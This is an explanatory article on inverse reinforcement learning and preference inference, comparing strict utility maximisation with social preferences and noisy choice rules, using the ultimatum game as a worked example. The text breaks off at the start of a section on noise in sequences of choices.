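# Learning what people value from their choices: social preferences and noisy choice compared with strict maximisation

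## The problem of inferring what people want from what they choose

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what a person values by watching what she picks. For example, a driver who keeps taking the longer road by the sea probably cares about the view. To try to make this inference exact, economists and computer scientists write a person's preferences as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much she values it. An observer can see only the options and choices, not the utility function, and so also needs a choice rule, which states how likely the person is to choose each option given its utility.

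An observer can predict people's behaviour without knowing their utility function, by copying the pattern of their past choices, but only while circumstances stay the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on this problem, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that the historical record is a poor guide to what buyers would do under a lower one. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed how people with those wants would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon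 dioxide emissions.

Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which is a utility function for a single step of a longer task, and finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The practical motive is that designers often cannot write the reward down. Scrambling an egg well, for example, is harder to score than winning at chess. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these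 estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The observer does not know the person's utility function but assumes that she already has one and acts on it. When a researcher writes about "learning a utility function", it is therefore the observer who learns, not the person finding out what she likes. She also doesn't have to be able to state her utility function. A cyclist can choose every morning between a steep hill and a flatter route that takes ten minutes longer without ever putting a number on the trade-off.

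The observer must also assume something about the choice rule. A person who always takes the option she values most makes the same choices in every situation as someone with exactly opposite values who always takes the option she values least, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), researchers must therefore either assume a model of how people behave, as most methods do, or learn one from additional data.

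### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game illustrates why the choice of assumptions matters. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares; if she refuses, both get nothing. Either way, the game then ends. A player's payoff is the money the rules assign to her. An observer can read the payoffs off the rules, but a player's utility, which is how much she values an outcome, may depend on more than her own payoff.

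A strategy is a full plan for playing a game. For the responder, this is an answer to every offer she might receive. A pure strategy fixes one answer for each offer, for instance "accept 3 dollars or more, refuse anything less". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the answers, such as a 60% chance of accepting 3 dollars. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

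Suppose now that the sum is 10 dollars, that offers come in whole dollars, and that both players care only about their own money and know this of each other. The prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the end. A responder who has been offered 1 dollar compares 1 dollar with nothing and accepts, and she accepts anything larger for the same reason. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. (An offer of zero would leave her indifferent, which is why textbooks speak of the smallest positive amount.)

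Nash equilibrium alone is too weak to give this prediction. Suppose the responder plans to refuse any offer below 5 dollars. The proposer's best reply is to offer 5, and the responder can then do no better than accept, so this pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists reject this equilibrium because the threat is not credible. A responder who cares only about money would accept 2 dollars if offered it. They therefore require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best replies to each other from every point of the game onward, including points that the players never reach.

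People do not play like this. In the first ultimatum experiment (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), proposers offered 36.7 percent of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40 percent and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Average offers differ a good deal from place to place. The mean was 26 percent among 21 participants in Peru and 51 percent among 11 in Japan, though groups this small provide only weak evidence. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers refused an offer of 30 percent.

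The median sum at stake in the pooled studies was only 10 dollars, but some experimenters put up far more, in one case 17.6 percent of a country's yearly income per head. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest stakes to the largest lowers the offered share by less than 6 percentage points, so small stakes alone do not seem to explain the offers. Responders refuse less often when more money is at stake, which suggests that they care about money, but not only about money.

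An observer can learn more about preferences from the responder than from the proposer. A generous offer has at least two explanations, since the proposer may like fairness or may expect the responder to reject a low offer. The observer cannot tell which without knowing what the proposer believes about her. The responder does not have to guess, because she knows exactly what both players will get from each of her two options.

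### Two assumptions, and how to drop either of them

A responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 may have disliked getting 2 while the proposer got 8, and preferred that nobody get anything. Or she may have wanted the 2 dollars and refused by mistake. The first explanation requires the observer to change the utility function, while the second requires changing only the choice rule.

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, encountered this problem while building a computer program that negotiates with people. They identified two assumptions in earlier work on learning utility functions, citing Ng and Russell's paper and a 2001 paper by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit. The first was that utility depends directly on the outcomes of the game. In a setting with several people, this means that each person's utility depends only on their own outcomes, and not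 on how they feel about how others fare. The second was that people choose the pure strategy that maximises their utility. Gal and colleagues dropped both assumptions at once, which can easily give the impression that the two belong together.

The assumption that people care only about their own money has a different standing in the theory from the assumption that they always choose the best option. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a framework called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount on later rewards. A responder deciding whether to accept a proposed split of money faces about the smallest such process. The offer is the state, accepting and refusing are the actions, and nothing comes afterwards. The description of a state can include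 another person's money, so the first assumption only concerns what goes into the reward function, and a researcher can revise it without changing the rest of the framework.

The second criticism is more fundamental. In a Markov decision process, one action in each state is generally better than all the others, so the optimal behaviour is a pure strategy, which always takes that action. But as Rawat and Rust point out, people in what the observer records as the same state typically choose differently, and a model that allows only one action per state cannot explain this. Economists usually explain it by supposing that the person reacts to something the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood, so her choices may look random even though she is following a pure strategy. Gal and colleagues also had real errors in mind. An observer can treat both as noisy choice, a choice rule under which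 a person sometimes takes an option that is worse by the utility function the observer ascribes to her. Since 2004 such rules have become common in inverse reinforcement learning as well, so this criticism no longer fits the field.

Each assumption can be kept or dropped independently of the other, which gives four combinations. The table below shows how a responder in each one treats low but positive offers. Under strict choice, she always takes an option with the highest utility. Under noisy choice, the usual condition applies: she is always more likely to choose the better of two options, and her errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

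| | Strict choice | Noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish utility** (own payoff only) | Accepts every positive offer, every time | Accepts every positive offer more often than not; refuses small ones most often |
| **Social utility** (others' payoffs count too) | Refuses every offer below a fixed cutoff and accepts every offer above it | Accepts more often as offers rise, with no sharp cutoff; can refuse low offers more often than not |

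The top left cell holds the textbook prediction for the ultimatum game and the early work that Gal and colleagues criticised. Their own model belongs in the bottom right. The other two cells are also occupied, which shows that either assumption can be made without the other.

Many of the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey are in the top right. In these models, a person's reward depends on her own situation and action, not on anyone else's welfare, and her choices look random because of influences the observer can't see. This may be adequate for studying car purchases or commuting.

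A recent model of the ultimatum game combines social preferences with strict maximisation. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) gives the responder a utility function with terms for ending up behind the other player and for ending up ahead, plus a moral term for how things would go if everybody acted as she does. She picks the lowest offer she will accept to maximise this utility and applies that cutoff without error, so when she turns down money, it is not a mistake. She refuses some positive offers if and only if she puts a positive weight on being behind, which the paper calls spite. The moral term can raise her cutoff, but cannot produce a refusal without spite.

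The way an experimenter collects answers can hide whether a person maximises strictly or chooses noisily. Some ultimatum experiments use the strategy method, where the responder commits herself before she sees the offer. In all the strategy-method studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues included, responders named the lowest amount they would accept. This answer records a pure strategy with a sharp cutoff, even if the responder would sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same offer. Responders are also less willing to accept under this method than when they answer an actual offer, although the money at stake is the same. A utility function over payoffs, whether selfish or social, does not explain that difference.

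### A running example

An invented example lets us compare the four combinations on the same numbers. A responder receives offers of 4, 3 and 2 dollars out of 10, ten times each, and answers each offer as it arrives.

| Offer to her | Proposer keeps | She is behind by | She accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars | 6 dollars | 2 dollars | 9 of 10 |
| 3 dollars | 7 dollars | 4 dollars | 6 of 10 |
| 2 dollars | 8 dollars | 6 dollars | 2 of 10 |

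Her utility has this form:

utility of accepting = *w* × (her money) − *a* × (the amount by which she is behind)

utility of refusing = 0

*w* is the weight she puts on her own money, and *a* is her envy parameter, the weight she puts on having less than the other player. The utility is selfish when *a* = 0 and social when *a* is above zero, so the formula covers both rows of the table of combinations. Refusing has utility 0 because both players get nothing, so she has no money and is not behind. The observer knows the rules of the game and has the thirty answers, but does not know *w*, *a* or the choice rule.

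## Learning a utility function by assuming that people maximise it

If a person always takes the option she values most, each choice limits what her utility function can be. The option she took must have at least as much utility as every option she passed up, and an observer can write this as an inequality. In the running example, accepting 4 dollars leaves the responder 2 dollars behind and refusing has utility 0, so an acceptance means that 4*w* − 2*a* is at least 0. (The same reasoning extends to games in which people must anticipate one another, if the observer assumes that they play an exact equilibrium.)

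The responder in the running example gave mixed answers, so it helps to begin with a more orderly one. Suppose she has the same form of utility function, but always accepts 4 and 3 dollars and always refuses 2. Her answers give three inequalities:

- Accepting 4 dollars: 4*w* − 2*a* ≥ 0, so *a* is at most 2*w*.
- Accepting 3 dollars: 3*w* − 4*a* ≥ 0, so *a* is at most 0.75*w*.
- Refusing 2 dollars: 2*w* − 6*a* ≤ 0, so *a* is at least a third of *w*.

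Her envy parameter therefore lies between a third and three quarters of the weight she puts on money. The observer can learn only the ratio of these two weights, because doubling both doubles every utility and changes none of her choices. Setting *w* = *a* = 0 also fits her choices, but this solution is useless. Someone who values nothing is indifferent between all options, so any choice maximises her utility.

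### Ng and Russell's condition

The responder's decision ends the game, but a driver's or a pilot's choice matters partly because of the situations it leads to. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived the corresponding inequality for sequences of choices.

They used a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, so the reward function is a list *R* with one number for each state. Each action *a* has a table *P*ₐ, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that taking the action in state *i* leads to state *j*. (Here *a* is an action, not the envy parameter from the running example.) A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards by the same proportion for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

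Suppose that the observer knows all of this except *R*, and also knows the person's policy. Call the action she takes in each state *a*₁, and its table *P*₁. Let *V* be the list of values of the states, where the value of a state is the total discounted reward she can expect from there onward if she keeps to her policy. This is the reward of the state she is in plus the discounted value of wherever she lands next:

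*V* = *R* + γ*P*₁*V*, and therefore *V* = (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R*

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The inverse matrix equals *I* + γ*P*₁ + γ²*P*₁² + …, so it adds up how often she will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. The observer can then explain a driver's choice of a dull motorway by the pleasant places it leads to, rather than by a love of motorways.

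Her policy is optimal if and only if she could never gain by switching to another action for one step. The reward of her present state is the same whatever she does, so only the expected value of the next state matters. For every other action *a*, this requires *P*₁*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V*. Substituting the expression for *V* gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

The condition must hold in every state. Everything to the left of *R* is known, so the condition gives linear inequalities on the unknown rewards, as in the ultimatum game.

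Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to spend the day at the coast or in town. She can reach either from the other, and she always picks the coast. This gives two states and two actions. When we put them into the formula, the discount factor cancels, so the only condition is that the reward at the coast must be at least the reward in town.

### Choosing one reward function among many

The reward *R* = 0 always satisfies the condition, because the left side is then 0. Any reward that is the same in every state also satisfies it, since no action can then lead anywhere better. Usually infinitely many other rewards do too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function.

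Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences about what a good answer looks like, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the intuition behind them. A reward function should separate the observed policy clearly from its rivals, so the observer maximises the margin, the gap in value between the action the person takes and the next best one. It should also be simple, so the observer subtracts a penalty for the size of the rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. The full problem is to maximise

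(sum over all states of the margin) − *c* × (sum of the absolute sizes of the rewards)

while respecting the inequalities and keeping every reward between −*R*max and *R*max. Without such a limit, multiplying all the rewards could make the margin as large as one liked. The number *c* sets the strength of the penalty. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

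In the coast example, the margin in each of the two states is the coast's reward minus the town's. If we set *R*max to 1, any *c* below 2 yields a reward of 1 for the coast and −1 for the town. If *c* is above 2, the penalty meant to keep the answer simple makes both rewards zero, which is the useless answer again. The woman has done nothing to show that she dislikes town, and the −1 comes entirely from the preference for a wide margin. The preferences for a wide margin and a simple answer are not evidence about the person. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes them as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution.

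Komanduru and Honorio also studied an observer who has to estimate the tables of probabilities from data. If some reward function makes the observed actions strictly better than all others, then with *n* states and *k* actions, on the order of *n*² log(*nk*) observations are enough to find a reward function under which the person's policy really is optimal. If every reward function that fits leaves the observed action tied with another, small errors in the estimates can make the answer wrong, and no finite amount of data guarantees a correct one.

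### Learning from recorded journeys

An observer rarely knows what a person would do in every state. More often there are records of some journeys, each a sequence of states and actions, which researchers call trajectories. For this case Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as the traffic on a road or the view from it. The observer then has to find only the weights. The value of a policy becomes a weighted sum as well, of the total discounted amount of each feature that the person collects by following it. Averaging over the recorded journeys gives an estimate of these amounts. The algorithm then runs as follows:

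1. Start with one rival policy, picked at random.
2. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, under which the person's behaviour beats the rivals by the most.
3. Work out the best possible policy under those weights and add it to the rivals.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the answer settles.

If the weights are wrong, the best policy under them will probably differ from what the person does. In the next round, the observer must find weights that explain why the person did not follow that policy.

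Ng and Russell relaxed the inequalities here, because with only a handful of features there may be no utility function that makes a person's real behaviour exactly optimal. They allowed a rival policy to score higher than the person's, but applied a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

### Decision trees and a prior over utilities

Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent’s Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, started from decision trees. A decision tree maps every way a problem can unfold. It branches wherever the person makes a choice and wherever chance intervenes, and each branch ends in an outcome. The observer knows the tree and the probabilities but not the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose a patient can have an operation that cures her with probability 0.7 and leaves her worse off with probability 0.3. If she agrees to it, the observer concludes that

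0.7 × utility of being cured + 0.3 × utility of being worse off ≥ utility of staying as she is

This inequality is linear too. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University that builds on this method, describes how the inequalities together define a feasible space, the set of utility functions that could explain everything the person did.

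The calculation is harder when the observer has seen her decide at only some points of the tree. The value of an early choice depends on what she would do later, at points she never reached. She would take the best option there, but which one is best depends on the utilities the observer is trying to find, so the inequality is no longer linear. Chajewska and colleagues replaced it with a looser one, which compares the most the chosen option could be worth with the least the rejected option could be worth. The true utility function always satisfies this inequality, but so do some false ones. Hansen and colleagues measured the effect of this looseness in FLUF, an earlier program that uses the same kind of bounds. It could reproduce only about 80 percent of the cases it had just learned from, although the simulated person's preferences never changed.

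Chajewska and colleagues used a prior to choose a utility function within the feasible space. A prior is a probability distribution over utility functions that describes what the observer believes before seeing any choices. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2013) describes how to estimate one from a database of people who have already stated parts of their utility functions. The observer then rules out the utility functions that contradict the observed choices and picks one that is likely among those left. Suppose the observer of the orderly responder thinks at first that her ratio of envy to money is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. After her three answers, it is equally likely to be anywhere from a third to three quarters. If most people like her have low envy, the best guess moves towards a third.

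A prior thus replaces Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins with information about other people. It also rules out the zero solution in ordinary cases, because a smooth distribution gives no probability to any single point. FLUF needs no prior. It excludes the zero solution with strict inequalities and chooses the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible space.

The choice of utility function within the feasible space matters as soon as circumstances change. Suppose the orderly responder next receives an offer of 4 dollars out of 14, which would leave her 6 dollars behind. She will accept only if *a* is no more than two thirds of *w*. Ratios of 0.5 and 0.7 both fit her earlier answers, but she would accept if the ratio were 0.5 and refuse if it were 0.7. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, proved a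 similar result for utility functions that represent a person's attitude to risk. Some of the functions that fit a person's behaviour in one environment give wrong predictions in another, and watching the person in several environments reduces the problem.

### What happens when answers conflict

The responder in the running example sometimes accepted and sometimes refused each offer. She accepted 4 dollars nine times, which requires 4*w* − 2*a* ≥ 0, and refused it once, which requires 4*w* − 2*a* ≤ 0. Both can hold only if she is indifferent, so 4*w* = 2*a*. Similarly, her answers to the offer of 3 dollars require 3*w* = 4*a*. In the first equation *a* is twice *w*, and in the second it is three quarters of *w*, so both hold only if *w* = *a* = 0.

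So the zero solution, which was one of many for the orderly responder, is the only one here. The observer must conclude that the responder cares about neither money nor fairness, even though she accepted 4 dollars far more often than 2. A prior does not help, because it assigns this single point zero probability.

An observer who assumes strict maximisation considers only whether a person ever gave an answer, not how often. Nine acceptances and one refusal of an offer therefore have the same effect as five of each. More data make the inference worse, because anyone with a small chance of making a mistake will eventually give both answers to every offer.

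With less data, the observer might not see the conflict. Suppose the observer saw only one answer to each offer, and the responder's real chances of accepting were 90, 60 and 20 percent. If we assume that she likes money, some utility function would fit her three answers 86 percent of the time, but which one would depend on chance. She has a 43 percent chance of behaving like the orderly responder. She has a 29 percent chance of accepting only the 4 dollars, which would put her envy parameter between 0.75 and 2 times *w*. In the remaining cases that fit, she either accepts every offer, and the observer infers even lower envy, or refuses every offer, and the observer infers even higher envy. Finding a utility function that explains every choice is therefore weak evidence that the person maximises it.

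### Repairs that keep maximisation at the core

One repair is to let the inequalities fail by some amount, called slack, and to minimise the total slack. Ratliff and colleagues did this in 2006 with maximum margin planning, which the tutorial *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024) describes. They require the person's behaviour to score higher than each rival policy by a margin that grows the more the rival differs from what she did. They allow her behaviour to miss these margins, but with a penalty. The useless solution, in which all weights are zero, would miss every margin and so be penalised.

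We can apply a simple version to the running example by setting *w* to 1, which rules out the zero solution, and choosing the *a* that minimises the total utility the responder loses through errors in her thirty answers. This gives *a* = 0.75. At this value she gains 2.5 in utility by accepting 4 dollars, is indifferent about 3 dollars, and loses 2.5 by accepting 2 dollars. Her errors are the one refusal of 4 dollars and the two acceptances of 2 dollars, through which she loses 7.5 in total, or 0.25 per answer. None of her ten answers to the offer of 3 dollars counts as an error.

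This is a sensible estimate, but much of the evidence doesn't affect it. If she had accepted 3 dollars in none of the ten cases, or in seven, *a* would still be 0.75. The estimate also gives no acceptance rates. It implies only that she should always accept 4 dollars, never accept 2, and either accept or reject 3.

Lazzati and Metelli mention a related 2024 method by Poiani and colleagues, in which the observer limits the waste in advance by assuming that the person's policy is within a set distance of the best possible one. The responder would satisfy this assumption if the limit were at least 0.25 per answer. Both approaches treat error as lost utility, whatever caused it.

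Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, assumed that a person has one true utility function and that her inconsistent behaviour deviates from it at random. They pointed out that standard methods assume some utility function accounts for everything the person did. This is rarely true of real decisions, and the methods may then find only a trivial function. They worked with influence diagrams, which describe the same problems as decision trees but more compactly, with one node for each decision, chance event and source of utility. One of their algorithms processes all the observations together. The other updates its estimate as observations arrive, which suits people whose preferences change over time. In their experiments, both algorithms moved towards the true utility function even with very few observations.

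Hansen and colleagues considered another explanation. If a person chooses differently in the same situation, then either the options are equally good to her or her behaviour has changed. If her behaviour has changed, she made no mistake. She maximised one utility function last month and maximises another today, and the observer is wrong to combine constraints from both periods. That could explain a responder who accepted 3 dollars six times in a row and then refused it four times, but it is much less plausible if the acceptances and refusals alternate.

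Any of these repairs can make a stable preference look like an error if the observer's model omits something that the person's choice depends on. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, people choose between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Most would probably gamble more readily if they had already earned 1,000 euros. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people maximise expected reward and that their choice depends only on the present state. If the description of the state leaves out past earnings, such a person seems inconsistent even though she is following a consistent rule.

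### Testing the 2004 criticism

Gal and colleagues' first objection is that the earlier methods left no place for social preferences. That fairly describes how researchers had used the methods, but the mathematics allows such preferences, because a state can include somebody else's money. The calculations above included the amount by which the responder is behind as a feature, along with her own money. The utility function that Gal and colleagues went on to learn is also a weighted sum of features, the form that Ng and Russell used for large problems.

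Leaving out the social feature, however, can lead to the useless solution even when the person never contradicts herself. Suppose an observer of the orderly responder fixes *a* at 0. Her acceptance of 4 dollars then means that *w* is at least 0, and her refusal of 2 dollars means that *w* is at most 0, so *w* must be 0. Adding the envy parameter solves this problem, and the choice rule can stay as strict as before.

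Adding further features of the offer cannot explain the choices of the responder who wavers. An offer of 3 dollars out of 10 has the same features each time she receives it, so accepting it has the same utility each time. Strict maximisation requires that utility to be at least 0 when she accepts and at most 0 when she refuses. Extra features could at most make her indifferent to all three offers, which would not explain why she accepts 4 dollars so much more often than 2. A better description of the outcomes therefore does not answer the objection to maximisation, which concerns the logic of the methods.

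Others noticed this too. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work, and Nielsen and Jensen published their method in the same year as the criticism. But Gal and colleagues wanted a program that makes offers to people, which requires estimating how likely a person is to accept each offer. Unlike slack, maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning give this probability, because they build chance into the choice rule.

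### When strict maximisation is good enough

Assuming strict maximisation works well when a person rarely errs and her errors are small compared with the differences between her options. Skilled performance often meets these conditions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from his recorded flights. They used the learned reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

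Assuming maximisation can also be enough when the observer wants to do a task as well as the person does and doesn't need to know what she values. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a program that collects the same amount of every feature as the expert earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are. The program therefore also loses as much reward as the expert does through her mistakes. If the responder's true *a* is 0.75, her thirty answers earn her a utility of 17.5, and a program that matched her totals would earn the same. The best policy would earn 25.

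Arora and Doshi recommend judging a learned reward function in a similar way. Comparing it with the true one number by number is misleading, because rescaling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small difference in a few states can change behaviour greatly. They suggest finding the best policy under the learned rewards and measuring how much value it loses under the true ones. This is possible only in tests where the researcher knows the true rewards.

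With real people, an observer can instead offer the same choice repeatedly and see whether the answer stays the same. The responder accepts an offer of 4 dollars nine times out of ten, so strict maximisation is a tolerable approximation of her behaviour there. It is a poor approximation at 3 dollars, which she accepts six times out of ten.

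## Letting choices deviate from the utility

To describe the responder's answers to the offers of 4 dollars and 3 dollars with a single choice rule, the observer needs one under which people deviate from their utility more often when less is at stake. The most common such rule is the logit choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its utility). The sensitivity λ sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and as λ grows her choices approach strict maximisation. Machine learning researchers also call this rule softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and many write β for λ and call it the rationality level.

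### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived a rule of this kind in 1959 by assuming that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden connected the formula to utility by assuming that each option's utility is subject to a random shock and that the person chooses the option with the highest total. The shock stands for whatever makes her choices noisy, such as a lapse of attention.

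The logit rule follows if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a shock below *x* is exp(−exp(−λ*x*)). A small λ means large shocks. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Suppose option *j* has utility *U*ⱼ and receives the shock *x*. It wins if every other option *k* has a shock below *U*ⱼ − *U*ₖ + *x*.
2. Because the shocks are independent, the chance of this is a product with one factor for each rival. If we write *t* for exp(−λ*x*), the product is exp(−*tS*), where *S* is the sum of exp(λ(*U*ₖ − *U*ⱼ)) over the rivals.
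3. The shock *x* is itself random. The formula for the Gumbel distribution implies that *t* has the density exp(−*t*) over the positive numbers, so the average of exp(−*tS*) is the integral of exp(−*t*(1 + *S*)), which equals 1/(1 + *S*).
4. Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(λ*U*ⱼ) gives exp(λ*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(λ*U*ₖ) over all the options, including *j*.

With only two options, what matters is the difference *d* between their utilities:

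probability of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ*d*))

This is an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, which passes through one half where the options are equally good. It also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. The odds of taking the worse option are exp(−λ × the utility lost), so at λ = 1 each extra unit of utility at stake divides the odds of a mistake by about 2.7. Because the odds fall exponentially while the loss grows only linearly, a person with λ = 1 never loses more than 0.28 units per choice on average, however much is at stake.

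### Fitting the thirty answers

Suppose the responder in the running example has *w* = 1 and *a* = 0.6, and λ = 1. Refusing has utility 0, so the difference *d* is the utility of accepting.

| Offer | Utility of accepting | Predicted chance of accepting | She accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 0.94 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 dollars | 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | 0.65 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 dollars | 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 | 0.17 | 2 of 10 |

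The observer measures the fit by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to her thirty answers. This sum, called the log-likelihood, is about −15.2, and values closer to zero are better. Tossing a coin for every answer would give −20.8, so the model makes her answers about 270 times as probable as a coin does. Strict maximisation could fit them only with the zero solution.

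The observer can improve the weights by following the gradient, the slope of the log-likelihood in each direction. If *y* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, and *p* is the predicted chance of accepting, then

- slope for *w* = λ × sum of (*y* − *p*) × (her money)
- slope for *a* = −λ × sum of (*y* − *p*) × (the amount by which she is behind)

Each answer thus contributes to the slopes in proportion to how surprising it was. The slopes are zero when the model's expected totals match the real ones. With the weights above, the expected total value of the offers she accepts is 60.4 dollars, but the real total is 58 dollars. Adjusting the weights until both totals match gives *w* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.50, with a log-likelihood of −15.0. (This is the same solution as *w* = 1, *a* = 0.62 and λ = 0.80, because only the products of λ with the weights affect her choices.) The log-likelihood has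 a single peak, so the observer cannot get stuck on a lower one. Thirty answers are too few to distinguish this solution clearly from the round numbers in the table, which are easier to work with.

### What it costs to ignore the noise

Suppose a proposer cares only about money, can offer only whole dollars, and knows that the responder has *w* = 1 and *a* = 0.6. If he treats this utility as an exact rule, he expects her to accept 3 dollars, which gives her a utility of 0.6, and refuse 2. He therefore offers 3 and expects to keep 7. But she accepts that offer only 65 percent of the time, so he earns about 4.52 dollars on average. Offering 4 dollars would earn him about 5.66 on average, a quarter more, and offering 5 would earn him 4.97.

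He lost the money because the lowest offer that is acceptable under a strict model is usually close to the responder's point of indifference, where her answers are least predictable. Anyone who uses a strict model to find the best offer will tend to choose one near that point.

### Other kinds of noise

The simplest alternative to the logit rule is a constant tremble, under which the person takes the better option except in a fixed share of cases. If *a* is between a third and three quarters of *w*, seven of the responder's thirty answers are errors, so the best estimate of the tremble is 23 percent. The log-likelihood is −16.3, somewhat worse than under the logit rule. Every value of *a* in that range fits equally well, because a tremble is equally likely in important and trivial choices, so the observer cannot infer the strength of a preference from the frequency of errors.

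A proposer who believed in the tremble would also make the mistake of offering 3 dollars instead of 4. He would expect to earn 5.37 dollars by offering 3 and 4.60 by offering 4, but at the responder's actual acceptance rates, the offers earn 4.20 and 5.40. Allowing for noise helps him only if he assumes roughly the right kind of noise.

The probit rule assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, while the logit rule assumes a Gumbel distribution. The two rules are nearly indistinguishable for ordinary choices, but mistakes that lose a lot of utility are much rarer under the probit rule. With shocks of equal spread, a mistake that loses 8 units of utility happens about once in 3,000 choices under the logit rule at λ = 1, and once in roughly 200,000 under the probit rule.

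Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, compared the logit and probit rules as models of how people judge each other's tastes. They showed 85 students 47 choices between bags of sweets or sets of electric shocks, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking, or a tolerance, for one particular item. They then computed the ranking that an observer would reach by assuming each rule and reasoning backwards from the choices. For sweets, the rank correlation with the students' average ranking was 0.98 under the logit rule and 0.97 under the probit rule. For shocks, it was 0.90 under both.

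The probit rule has no simple formula when there are several options, but it allows the shocks to similar options to be correlated. The logit rule doesn't allow this correlation, which causes the problem in McFadden's example of the red bus and the blue bus. Suppose a commuter is as likely to drive as to take the red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She will presumably still drive half the time, but the logit rule predicts that she will drive a third of the time. Jern and colleagues point out that an observer who uses this rule and sees her drive will infer a stronger liking for the car if there were two buses than if there was one. The problem does not arise for the ultimatum responder, who has only two options.

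Under random preferences, the weights change from one choice to the next, and the person strictly maximises utility with her current weights. If the responder's *a* is at most *w*/3 in 20 percent of choices, at most 3*w*/4 in 60 percent and at most 2*w* in 90 percent, the model reproduces her acceptance rates exactly without assuming that she ever makes an error.

An equal split would help to separate these explanations, since it leaves her with 5 dollars and nobody to envy.

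| Choice rule | Predicted acceptance of 4, 3 and 2 dollars | Predicted refusal of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tremble | 77%, 77%, 23% | 23% |
| Logit | 94%, 65%, 17% | 0.7% |
| Probit, with shocks of equal spread | 94%, 63%, 19% | 0.3% |
| Random preferences | 90%, 60%, 20% | never |

A few dozen equal splits would be enough to detect a tremble of this size, but telling the other three apart this way would take hundreds of answers or more.

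### Noise in sequences of choices

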